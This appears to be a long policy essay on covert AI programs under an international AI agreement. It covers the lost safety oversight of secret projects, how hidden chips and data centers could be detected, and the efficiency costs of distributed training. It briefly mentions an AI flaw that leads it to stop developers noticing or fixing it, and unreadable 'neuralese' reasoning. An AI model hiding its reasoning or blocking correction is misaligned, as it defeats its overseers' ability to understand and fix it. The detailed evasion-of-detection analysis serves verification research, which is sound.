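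The most obvious loss is outside evaluation. A company can give its model to independent testers, but a covert program could not do so without revealing its existence to them. In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo predicted that only a few dozen people would be responsible for working out whether a secret project's latest AI was aligned, meaning that it had the goals and limits its developers intended. Officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak. He recalls that physicists on the secret Manhattan Project had to decide whether the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. He expects AI developers to have equally serious arguments, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation". He most fears a flaw that leads an AI to stop its developers from noticing or fixing that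 flaw. A small team that wants to believe it has been careful could easily miss it.

Kokotajlo was writing about a known company that hides its progress with the president's help. A state breaking an agreement would have more to hide, so his reasoning should apply to that state at least as strongly.

Secrecy also cuts a program off from other people's help with safety. Belrose argues that alignment research depends on feedback, because researchers have to try ideas on real models, see what fails and correct it. Researchers in a covert program could read published safety research, but they couldn't describe their own model's strange behavior to outsiders, either to ask whether anyone had seen it or to warn them. How much this matters depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, the permitted projects would be ahead, and their researchers would probably have published work on models like the hidden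 one. Under MIRI's draft, a covert program might be the first to reach a dangerous level, so its researchers would have nobody else's experience to draw on.

Fewer people inside a hidden program could object to it. Compartmentalization, giving each worker only the information needed for one task, leaves most staff unable to judge the whole program. Kokotajlo expects automation by AI to let secret research proceed with fewer people than Dragonfly and Maven, two Google projects that employees protested after learning of them. He also thinks a president who knew about the secret program would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. If a state were breaking an agreement, a worker who reported a safety problem to outsiders would also expose the violation.

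If a known company lost control of a model, it could warn other companies and ask its government for help. The leaders of a covert program could do so only by admitting that they had broken the agreement, which might bring sanctions or an attack. They might try to contain the problem themselves and lose time in which outsiders could have helped. Severe punishment discourages people from starting a covert program but also from reporting an accident. An agreement could promise leniency to anyone who reported an emergency, though this would weaken the deterrent.

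A ban might also change who develops AI. In *We’re Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, discussed the possibility of regulation with so many loopholes that it would rely on companies' honor. He feared that people worried about AI would stop developing it while "people less concerned about risks race ahead". Belrose similarly predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to laboratories in countries without a pause. A covert program could also attract less cautious people, since someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone is unlikely to volunteer. But a government can order engineers to take part, so the effect may be stronger among the leaders who choose to start the program than among the staff.

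A state would probably put a hidden program under its armed forces or intelligence services, which already have guarded sites and secret budgets. Critics worry that such a program would concentrate on weapons, with little oversight from courts or legislatures. Belrose expects the race to build human-level AI to be an arms race "in the literal sense". Military control might make accidents less likely if it brought stricter discipline, but a few officers and politicians would still control very powerful AI.

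Finally, rival governments would have to guess what the program could do. A government that suspected a rival of being close to superintelligence might start its own covert program, skip safety tests to save time, or attack the wrong site. Rivals might guess fairly well, though. Kokotajlo expects Chinese spies to learn about a secret American project even if the American public does not, and notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If he is right, secrecy would be less effective at confusing rivals than at keeping a program's own citizens from objecting.

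Nobody has measured any of these effects in a covert AI program. The loss of outside evaluators and the fear of reporting an accident seem the most certain, because both follow from having to hide. The effects of selection and military control depend on who runs the program.

### Kokotajlo's case for publishing the research

Kokotajlo shares many of these fears, but he concludes that governments should make an agreement and require the permitted work to be public. He used to think openness was harmful because it would intensify the race between developers, but he later decided that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway. He also came to think even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse the power that secret control of advanced AI would give them.

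As a compromise, Kokotajlo's 2025 essay recommended keeping a model's trained parameters from terrorists while telling the public what the most advanced systems can do. Companies would publish their internal test scores once their models passed a certain level, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models. They would also publish a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system does not endanger the public, and let their employees criticize it without prior approval. Kokotajlo claimed that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety. He didn't show how he got that range, but going from a few dozen researchers to 10,000 would multiply their number by a few hundred, though many of them would know the models less well than the people who built them.

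Plan A goes much further. Under the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026), research data centers would make nearly all their code, experiments and training runs public, but trained parameters and some of the data would stay inside. Anyone could pay to run experiments on unfinished models there. Data centers that serve customers would keep their users' conversations private.

The planners think hidden programs are more dangerous mainly because they expect governments to regulate AI badly. Officials who want technical advice about an unreleased model have to get it mostly from the company that built it, whose employees have an obvious conflict of interest. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could check the employees' claims. Publication would also remove a reason to take risks, since rivals could copy any discovery at once. The planners give the example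 of "neuralese", AI reasoning that people can't read, which companies now have a motive to develop in case a competitor does so first. A government that wanted to cheat inside a declared data center would also have to fool everyone who might examine its records, instead of a small team of overworked auditors.

Publishing the research would also let hidden programs read it. The planners guess that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under their proposal. They put the figure at 47% if researchers worked behind a security barrier but could go home, and at 14% if researchers and auditors had to stay inside and send nothing out. They call these guesses very rough and say they are not security experts. They still prefer publication because they think "poor regulation is more concerning than covert projects". They would accept a somewhat stronger covert program in exchange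 for safer permitted ones.

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, the reader who wanted penalties for sharing discoveries took the opposite position. He pointed out that Google gave away the transformer by publishing it, and said it would be better if OpenAI's discoveries never left OpenAI. A member of the team replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases. The reader doubted that more information would help, since anyone still unconcerned after the last 20 years of progress had already ignored plenty of it. Their disagreement matters for covert programs because, if outside criticism rarely changes what developers do, a program loses little safety by avoiding it.

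Publication can also discourage safety research. The planners admit that a company might avoid testing its models for bad behavior if it had to publish embarrassing results. A covert program would not have to publish its results, so it could study its failures frankly if its leaders wanted to know about them.

### What the view has to show

If these arguments are right, a given developer's program would be more dangerous in secret than in the open. Even so, an agreement might not raise total risk, because it would make some developers stop and would delay those that hid. Total risk would rise only if the added danger from the hidden programs outweighed the benefits of the delay and of having fewer programs.

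An invented example shows how large the loss would have to be. Suppose there are ten open programs, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. Suppose an agreement then shuts down eight of the programs and the other two continue in secret. For the total risk to stay the same, each hidden program would need a nearly 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost five times the risk of an open one. If a shortage of chips gave each hidden program only an even chance of ever building a dangerous system, that system, once built, would need about a 19% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under Plan A, the hidden programs would need to add less risk to reach the same total, because the permitted programs would continue and carry some risk too.

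Critics also need to say what should be done if AI is too dangerous to build at full speed. Carlsmith says that people who admit this possibility but reject any serious restraint are in effect saying "our plan is to die" if it turns out to be true.

The first reply to the underground objection is that open development may be careless too. A covert program should be compared with the companies that actually exist, not with an ideal laboratory that welcomes inspectors and publishes its mistakes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei warned that commercial incentives could produce a "race to the bottom" and make AI's risks more acute. Kokotajlo estimated in his 2025 essay that companies typically announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after achieving it. Much of his warning about secrecy is a criticism of these companies.

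Outside evaluators already see less than the objection assumes. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence by a researcher at METR, describes how little access that organization has when it evaluates AI models. METR had just finished a report on the risk of losing control of AI at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its staff had to justify each question in advance and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they chose. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see all the information. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" without seeing the blueprints.

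Voluntary restraint has also been modest. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that continuing this practice would delay full automation of AI research by only about two weeks. Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an agreement.

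Even so, all four companies answered the METR researcher, stating that they did not use neuralese. The people running a covert program would have told METR nothing. Governments can also make a known company improve. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers hold back a model that shows signs of trouble, by choice or because they have to. A government can force a developer to hold back a model only if it knows about the program.

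## How much computing power could stay out of sight

The more chips a hidden program needs, the more likely a government is to notice it. To estimate how many chips might be hidden, investigators can track chips from the factory to their owners and count those that go missing. They can also look for the buildings that house the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these methods using public data, much of it from Epoch AI.

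### Following chips to their owners

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belonged to Chinese customers and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this figure as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

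These "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because the total matches Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. A million H100-equivalents could be as few as 400,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

The upper bound is a judgment, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't calculate how many of the 4.5 million chips investigators could trace. It is probably much too high for any one secret site. A chip with no publicly known owner may sit in an ordinary commercial data center whose operator had no reason to announce the purchase. But some traced chips could also be out of sight, because an inspector can know who bought a chip without knowing where it is now. The figures for Chinese owners in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also leave out smuggled chips.

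Public totals are also too imprecise to reveal a gap of this size. Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories. Its confidence interval for Google's own TPU chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range wider than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten think could be missing worldwide. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract retired chips, so some of the missing ones may have been scrapped. Governments that could read the manufacturers' own records would get much more accurate totals.

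Auditors could test those records by sampling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes picking exported chips at random and following each one through contracts, shipping manifests and transport logs to the facility that received it. Following every chip would be infeasible because the paperwork crosses many jurisdictions and intermediaries. The proposal is for today's export rules. Under an AI agreement, inspectors could count new chips at the factory, so they would need sampling mainly for chips already sold.

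Even if auditors found every chip in a random sample, many of the 20 million could still be missing. If they drew 300 and found them all, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing, but 1% would be 200,000 chips. To be equally confident that fewer than 10,000 were missing, they would have to draw about 6,000 and find them all.

### Finding the buildings

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the facilities housing 15% of the world's frontier chips. That figure probably dates from the launch of Epoch AI's database, when 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of some 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts coverage at 46% on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage rose as the researchers added sites that nobody was hiding,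 so the 15% figure doesn't imply that the other 85% of chips were hidden.

Analysts recognize an AI data center from above by its cooling equipment, its rows of backup generators and its electrical substation. Satellite images let Epoch AI follow work on Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from the first land clearing in October 2023 until the first building was running in June 2025, so the site was visible for 20 months before it did any computing. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) could even tell from colored blurs in one image that the cooling fans were turning. They estimate the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, so outsiders can find a site and still be unsure of its computing power by a factor of about four.

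Less efficient chips also make a site easier to find. The Huawei site's computing equipment needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 at Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Data Centers*. A country that depended on Huawei's current chips would need about two and a half times as much power for the same computing, and correspondingly more cooling.

Inspectors in China would start from poor public information. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They have mapped more than 1,000 facilities there, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity in total. A secret site drawing 150 megawatts would add only about 0.6% to that total, so inspectors would have to look for it building by building.

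### Why small sites are harder to find

Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size might occupy only 2,000 square meters but would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the site would look unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, ordinary commercial air conditioning is enough, and nothing outside the building would reveal the computing inside.

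Inspectors also have more places to check when they look for smaller data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, and far more businesses of other kinds use as much electricity.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from one open-source test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four misses are too few to set a precise threshold, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The test also involved facilities that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say investigators could not rule out that a state had hidden a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents,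 though one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records might reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, and very few of those use power as steadily as AI chips do. British Columbia's electric utility has already searched its network for cannabis growers who were stealing power, and it cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower used about as much power as 16 H100s would.

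Parshall accepts that grid data would not expose every site. Inspectors would also have to visit buildings, and in many of his scenarios they would make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as American workplace-safety inspectors make now. The method also depends on the utility's cooperation, so it should work better against a company or a criminal group than against a government that controls its own grid.

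Informants offer a better chance of catching a government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblower programs and checks on chip sales could still work if a violator spread its chips across fairly small clusters. Scher and colleagues point out that the server racks and cooling equipment in a large data center are unmistakable from inside, so an inspector following up a tip would easily recognize one. But a small site employs fewer people who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, finding hidden chips will become impractical before tracking new chips or monitoring declared ones does.

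### Scher's range

Scher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, or about 0.05% to 2.5% of the 20 million in the world at the end of 2025, though he prefaces this with "Nobody knows". The top of his range is half of Koopmanschap and Barten's upper bound, but theirs is roughly what might remain untraced in today's records, whereas he is guessing how much would stay hidden after governments had searched.

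These estimates also depend on when the agreement starts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Inspectors who missed 1% would miss about 150,000 H100-equivalents at the first figure and 200,000 at the second. If the stock doubled to 40 million during negotiations, they would miss 400,000. A long negotiation would also give a government more time to set chips aside before anyone counted them, so the percentage missed might rise too. Plan A assumes that about 1.5% of existing chips would stay hidden, which is within Scher's range.

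The width of the range matters a great deal because it affects which proposed limits a violator could break. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements, four of which set a maximum size for training runs. The limits run from 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft to 10^27 in the two most permissive. Suppose the hidden chips all work together at half their peak speed. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a violator would pass MIRI's limit in a little over a day but would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. With 500,000, it would reach 10^27 in about three weeks. The low end of Scher's guess is therefore enough to break the strictest limit, but better methods might make the run obsolete before it broke the loosest one.

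### Running 100,000 chips in secret

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts for the chips alone. Nvidia's server for eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, which brings the total to about 130 megawatts, the figure Scher and Thiergart use. The switches that connect the servers bring it to nearly 150 megawatts, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). Even without cooling, 130 to 150 megawatts is as much electricity as 110,000 to 125,000 average American households use, at Parshall's figure of 1.2 kilowatts each.

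Such a site would draw 13 to 15 times the 10-megawatt threshold. By the same arithmetic, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 7,000 or 8,000 H100s, somewhat fewer than Koopmanschap and Barten's round number.

Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. After six years at that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 10 megawatts. This would help only a program that could get new chips, because the chips it had hidden at the start would keep using as much power as before.

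Building a data center of 130 to 150 megawatts openly would cost $5 billion to $6 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the chips. A covert program would probably pay more, because it could not freely choose the cheapest location, contractors and suppliers.

Even an open site needs constant repairs. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of the largest version of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Fixing many common faults in large clusters requires a technician to unplug a part and plug it back in, or to clean dust off a fiber-optic cable. A hidden site would therefore need a regular supply of spare parts and a staff of technicians, any of whom might reveal it. The need for repairs is one reason Teague and colleagues consider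 underwater data centers a comparatively unlikely way to evade an agreement.

The problem grows with the size of the cluster. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have one for every half hour of work. If each fault stopped the whole run for a hypothetical ten minutes, Meta's cluster would lose about 5% of its time and the larger one a quarter. If secrecy slowed repairs so that each stoppage lasted half an hour, the larger cluster would lose half its time. Companies already operate clusters bigger than this, so they must have found ways to prevent many of the faults or recover from them quickly. But they can call in the manufacturer's engineers whenever something breaks, which a secret program might not be able to do.

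## What is lost by training across many small sites

A covert program could avoid running one conspicuous site by dividing its chips among smaller ones, but training a single model across those sites wastes some of the chips' computing power. Researchers have measured parts of this loss in open experiments on models far smaller than those at the frontier.

### Why chips usually sit close together

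At each small step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each parameter should change to improve the model's predictions. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. They then average their gradients and update every copy identically.

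The gradient contains one number for every parameter, so these exchanges are very large. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, trained over home internet connections that upload 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 of them, so the run would last around 5,000 years.

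Large models also don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split each model among many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results within each step. Engineers put the heaviest traffic on the fastest links, as *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same building exchange tens. No chip can start the next step until every chip has finished the last one, so one slow or broken chip delays all the others.

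### Letting the copies work alone

The way around this is to exchange results less often. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method), each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their results. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that on some problems this works as well as constant exchange while cutting the number of exchanges by a factor of up to the square root of the number of steps. A run of 10,000 steps might need only 100 exchanges. The proof covers convex problems, in which the error is shaped like a single bowl. Training a language model is not a convex problem, so whether the method works there has to be tested by experiment.

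Google DeepMind researchers adapted the idea to language models in 2023 as DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Every site starts a round with the same model, θ, and trains its copy on different text for H steps. Site m then has a changed model, θ_m, and sends out the difference, θ − θ_m. The sites average these differences and use the average to update θ, adding momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. Each site receives the new θ and starts the next round. Each exchange is as large as before but happens only once every H steps.

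Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three further changes: the sites exchange one portion of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and round each number they send to four bits. On a model with a billion parameters and two copies, this cut the data exchanged from 4,418 terabytes to 11 with no loss of quality. They estimate that the run would take about nine hours instead of 1,100 over a one-gigabit connection.

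The parts of this method seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use only one part, training during the exchange, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training broke down after about 900 steps, or about 500 with the settings Douillard and colleagues had recommended.

All these methods still made the sites wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google, 2026) removed that requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more text, and leaves out groups that have failed. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight independent groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could drop failed chips and carry on. Models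 of up to nine billion parameters matched the quality of those trained the ordinary way.

This would ease the repair problem at a hidden site, because a stoppage at one site would no longer halt the rest. The simulated failure rate was nearly six times what Meta experienced when it trained Llama 3. But the failures were artificial, and the experiments ran on Google's own network with only a few thousand real chips.

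### What each loss costs

Copies of a model that train on different text drift apart, and the longer they go without an exchange, the less useful their average becomes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) tested intervals between exchanges from one step to 300. Exchanging at every step gave the worst models, which the paper doesn't explain, but among the other intervals, longer ones gave worse models. Lengthening the interval did less harm to larger models. Slow connections push a program toward long intervals. For a model with 405 billion parameters, Charles and colleagues calculate that keeping the chips busy half the time requires a connection of about 127 gigabits per second in ordinary training, 3.6 at an interval of 50 steps, and 0.7 at 300 steps.

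The number of copies matters more. Ten copies trained on different text learn many of the same things, so averaging them gives much less than ten times the progress of one. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, with one, two, four or eight copies and an exchange every 30 steps. Each model got 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, regardless of the number of copies. They tuned the settings separately for each combination, fitted formulas to the results, and used the formulas to choose settings for models with four and ten billion parameters. The table shows how much higher the loss (prediction error) was than in ordinary training. A negative number means DiLoCo did better.

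| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Averaging generally harms larger models less, which is encouraging for training across many sites. With four copies, though, the penalty was no smaller at ten billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. This may be because Charles and colleagues did not tune the settings for the largest models directly.

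Even these small percentage increases in loss matter, because loss falls very slowly as models grow. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, making up a 1.1% higher loss takes a model about 12% larger, trained on 12% more text, which requires about 25% more computing. Epoch AI's estimate for eight copies is higher, at 1.5 times the computing, partly because it compares them with a single copy trained by DiLoCo, which slightly outperformed ordinary training. If every eightfold increase in copies multiplied the computing by 1.5 again, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much as one. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it assumes more than a thousand times as many copies as the experiments used.

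Better ways of averaging the sites' updates could reduce the performance penalty. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) compares several methods using eight to 128 copies of the model and the same total computing. With eight copies, a new rule for combining updates lowered the loss by more than 2% compared with DiLoCo, and its advantage was greatest with many copies. Changing the method each site uses for its training steps did about as well at eight copies. Combining the two changes added little at that scale, so a program can't estimate its total gain by adding up the published ones.

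Compressing updates harms the model less than one might expect. Douillard and colleagues saw no harm from rounding updates to four bits, although discarding some of the numbers made the model clearly worse. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) discarded far more in *Covenant-72B*. Each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using two bits for each value and 12 for its position, which made an update 146 times smaller. The site stored what it had not sent and added it to the next round's changes, so most of the information was delayed rather than lost. Their model did well, but they didn't train a second model of the same size without compression, so exactly how much compression hurts at that scale is unknown.

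Memory at each site also limits the size of the model, because DiLoCo requires every site to hold the whole model. Training normally stores three numbers per parameter, at four bytes each, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 1,200 gigabytes before counting intermediate results. DiLoCo adds two more numbers per parameter, though these can be kept in ordinary computer memory most of the time.

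The program can still use all its computing by training the small model for longer, but with diminishing returns. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so at the standard 20 tokens per parameter, 10^25 FLOP suits a model of about 290 billion parameters. If memory limited the model to 100 billion parameters, the same computing would cover about 17 trillion tokens, or eight times the standard ratio. Companies often overtrain smaller models because they are cheaper to run. A covert program short of chips might want to do the same, so the memory limit is not entirely a loss.

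Developers can also relax the memory limit by splitting one copy of the model across several sites. Avraham and colleagues trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters this way, over the internet for 40 days, using 330 contributed machines that were mostly consumer hardware. They compressed the signals passing between parts of the model about a hundredfold. The finished model was nearly as good as one trained centrally. The run processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster would have, so it needed about 1.6 times as much computing power to process the same text.

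### How the losses multiply

These losses multiply. Suppose that drift leaves 95% of the computing useful, averaging many copies leaves 50%, compression 95%, and overtraining a small model 70%, and that the chips spend 95% of their time computing rather than waiting for data. The last figure is about what Lidin and colleagues achieved, and the others are invented. Overall efficiency is then 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 30%, so the program would need 3.3 times as many chips as a single cluster doing the same job. If averaging left only 25%, it would need 6.7 times as many.

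*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP as costing about three times as much as a centralized one, with efficiency falling at larger scale.

A threefold loss of efficiency is large, but hidden chips could still pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft within days. At 30% efficiency, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about four days instead of little more than one. A violator with 500,000 would reach 10^27 FLOP in about eleven weeks instead of three. Eleven weeks is probably an underestimate, because spreading that many chips over small sites would mean averaging many more copies of the model.

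### Covenant-72B and the frontier

The largest public run of this kind is Covenant-72B, which the company Covenant AI organized over ordinary internet connections. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Participants could join and leave freely, and about 17 contributed to an average round. Each round had 20 minutes of training followed by an exchange that took 70 seconds. Exchanges took more than eight minutes for INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller model that the company Prime Intellect trained in a similar way.

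Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose a sensible ending to a passage, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 scored 84.3%. Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as much text, but Covenant-72B used newer data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method. Still, the results make a severe loss of quality at this scale unlikely.

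Epoch AI's estimates imply that xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run when it appeared in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI also found that the compute used in frontier runs had recently been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the gap is closer to ten thousandfold by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B would have fallen below the 10^24 FLOP threshold at which MIRI's draft bans training, though it would have needed approval.

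But Covenant-72B's size mostly reflects how many chips its organizers could attract. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs over the internet are technically feasible, but warns that developers have not tested many of the methods at scale or in combination. It doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, despite growth of about twentyfold a year. A government with its own hidden chips would not have to recruit volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes projects that one organization coordinates across several sites from community projects with no central coordinator. A state's covert program would be the first kind, so it wouldn't need Covenant AI's system for checking that strangers had done the work they were paid for.

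Kryś and colleagues also point out that exchanging less data doesn't reduce the amount of computing a model needs.

### A few large sites

A developer loses far less by splitting a run when the sites are large and have their own fiber-optic cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Together the data centers would draw 10 gigawatts and could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days.

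These sites would exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary training, so the copies of the model would stay identical. Each step would take nearly five seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange. Light would cross the 4,800 kilometers of fiber in about 24 milliseconds. The volume of data is a bigger obstacle than the distance, because it would require links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. But the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen the training run by five days at most.

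Small hidden sites are inefficient because they have slow connections and limited memory, and because there are many of them. The distance between them matters little. A covert program could hardly copy Epoch AI's network, because even the smallest site in it would draw 30 times the 10 megawatts above which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. According to Epoch AI, even companies with nothing to hide would rather build one large campus where they can, because a network is more complicated to run and needs permits in many places.

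### Work that needs less communication

All of this concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The attempts don't depend on each other, so separate sites can generate them and send back only the results. The sites can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for the newest one.

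Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as the machines doing the training, so about a fifth of the computing went into the part that needs close coordination. Kryś and colleagues cite independent tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They couldn't tell whether the cause was the distributed setup or a wider problem with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster.

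Small experiments can also run inside a single site, and experiments took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A program's loss therefore depends on how it divides its work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the work is pretraining at 30% efficiency and the other half is reinforcement learning and small experiments at 90%. The program would then need about 2.2 times as many chips as a centralized one, instead of 3.3. It would need fewer still if it could start from a model that someone else had pretrained.

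## Getting and maintaining AI chips without legitimate imports

Splitting a program among small sites can double or triple the number of chips it needs, and an AI agreement would block the ordinary ways of buying them. The best evidence on how many chips a determined buyer could still get comes from American export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has generally barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have taken large numbers there. Such smuggling is a form of chip diversion, which means moving AI chips to users or places the rules do not allow.

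The controls are much looser than a global agreement would be. Nvidia can still sell millions of chips a year to other countries, and any of those chips might later reach China, where reselling them is legal. Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centers. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post that draws on press reports, the Chinese company Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing this way. An American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for data centers that provide significant computing to companies based in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

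Under the strict agreements that MIRI and the AI Futures Project propose, new chips would go straight from the factory to monitored data centers, and participating governments would not tolerate an open resale market. A violator would therefore find far fewer chips for sale than Chinese buyers have found.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

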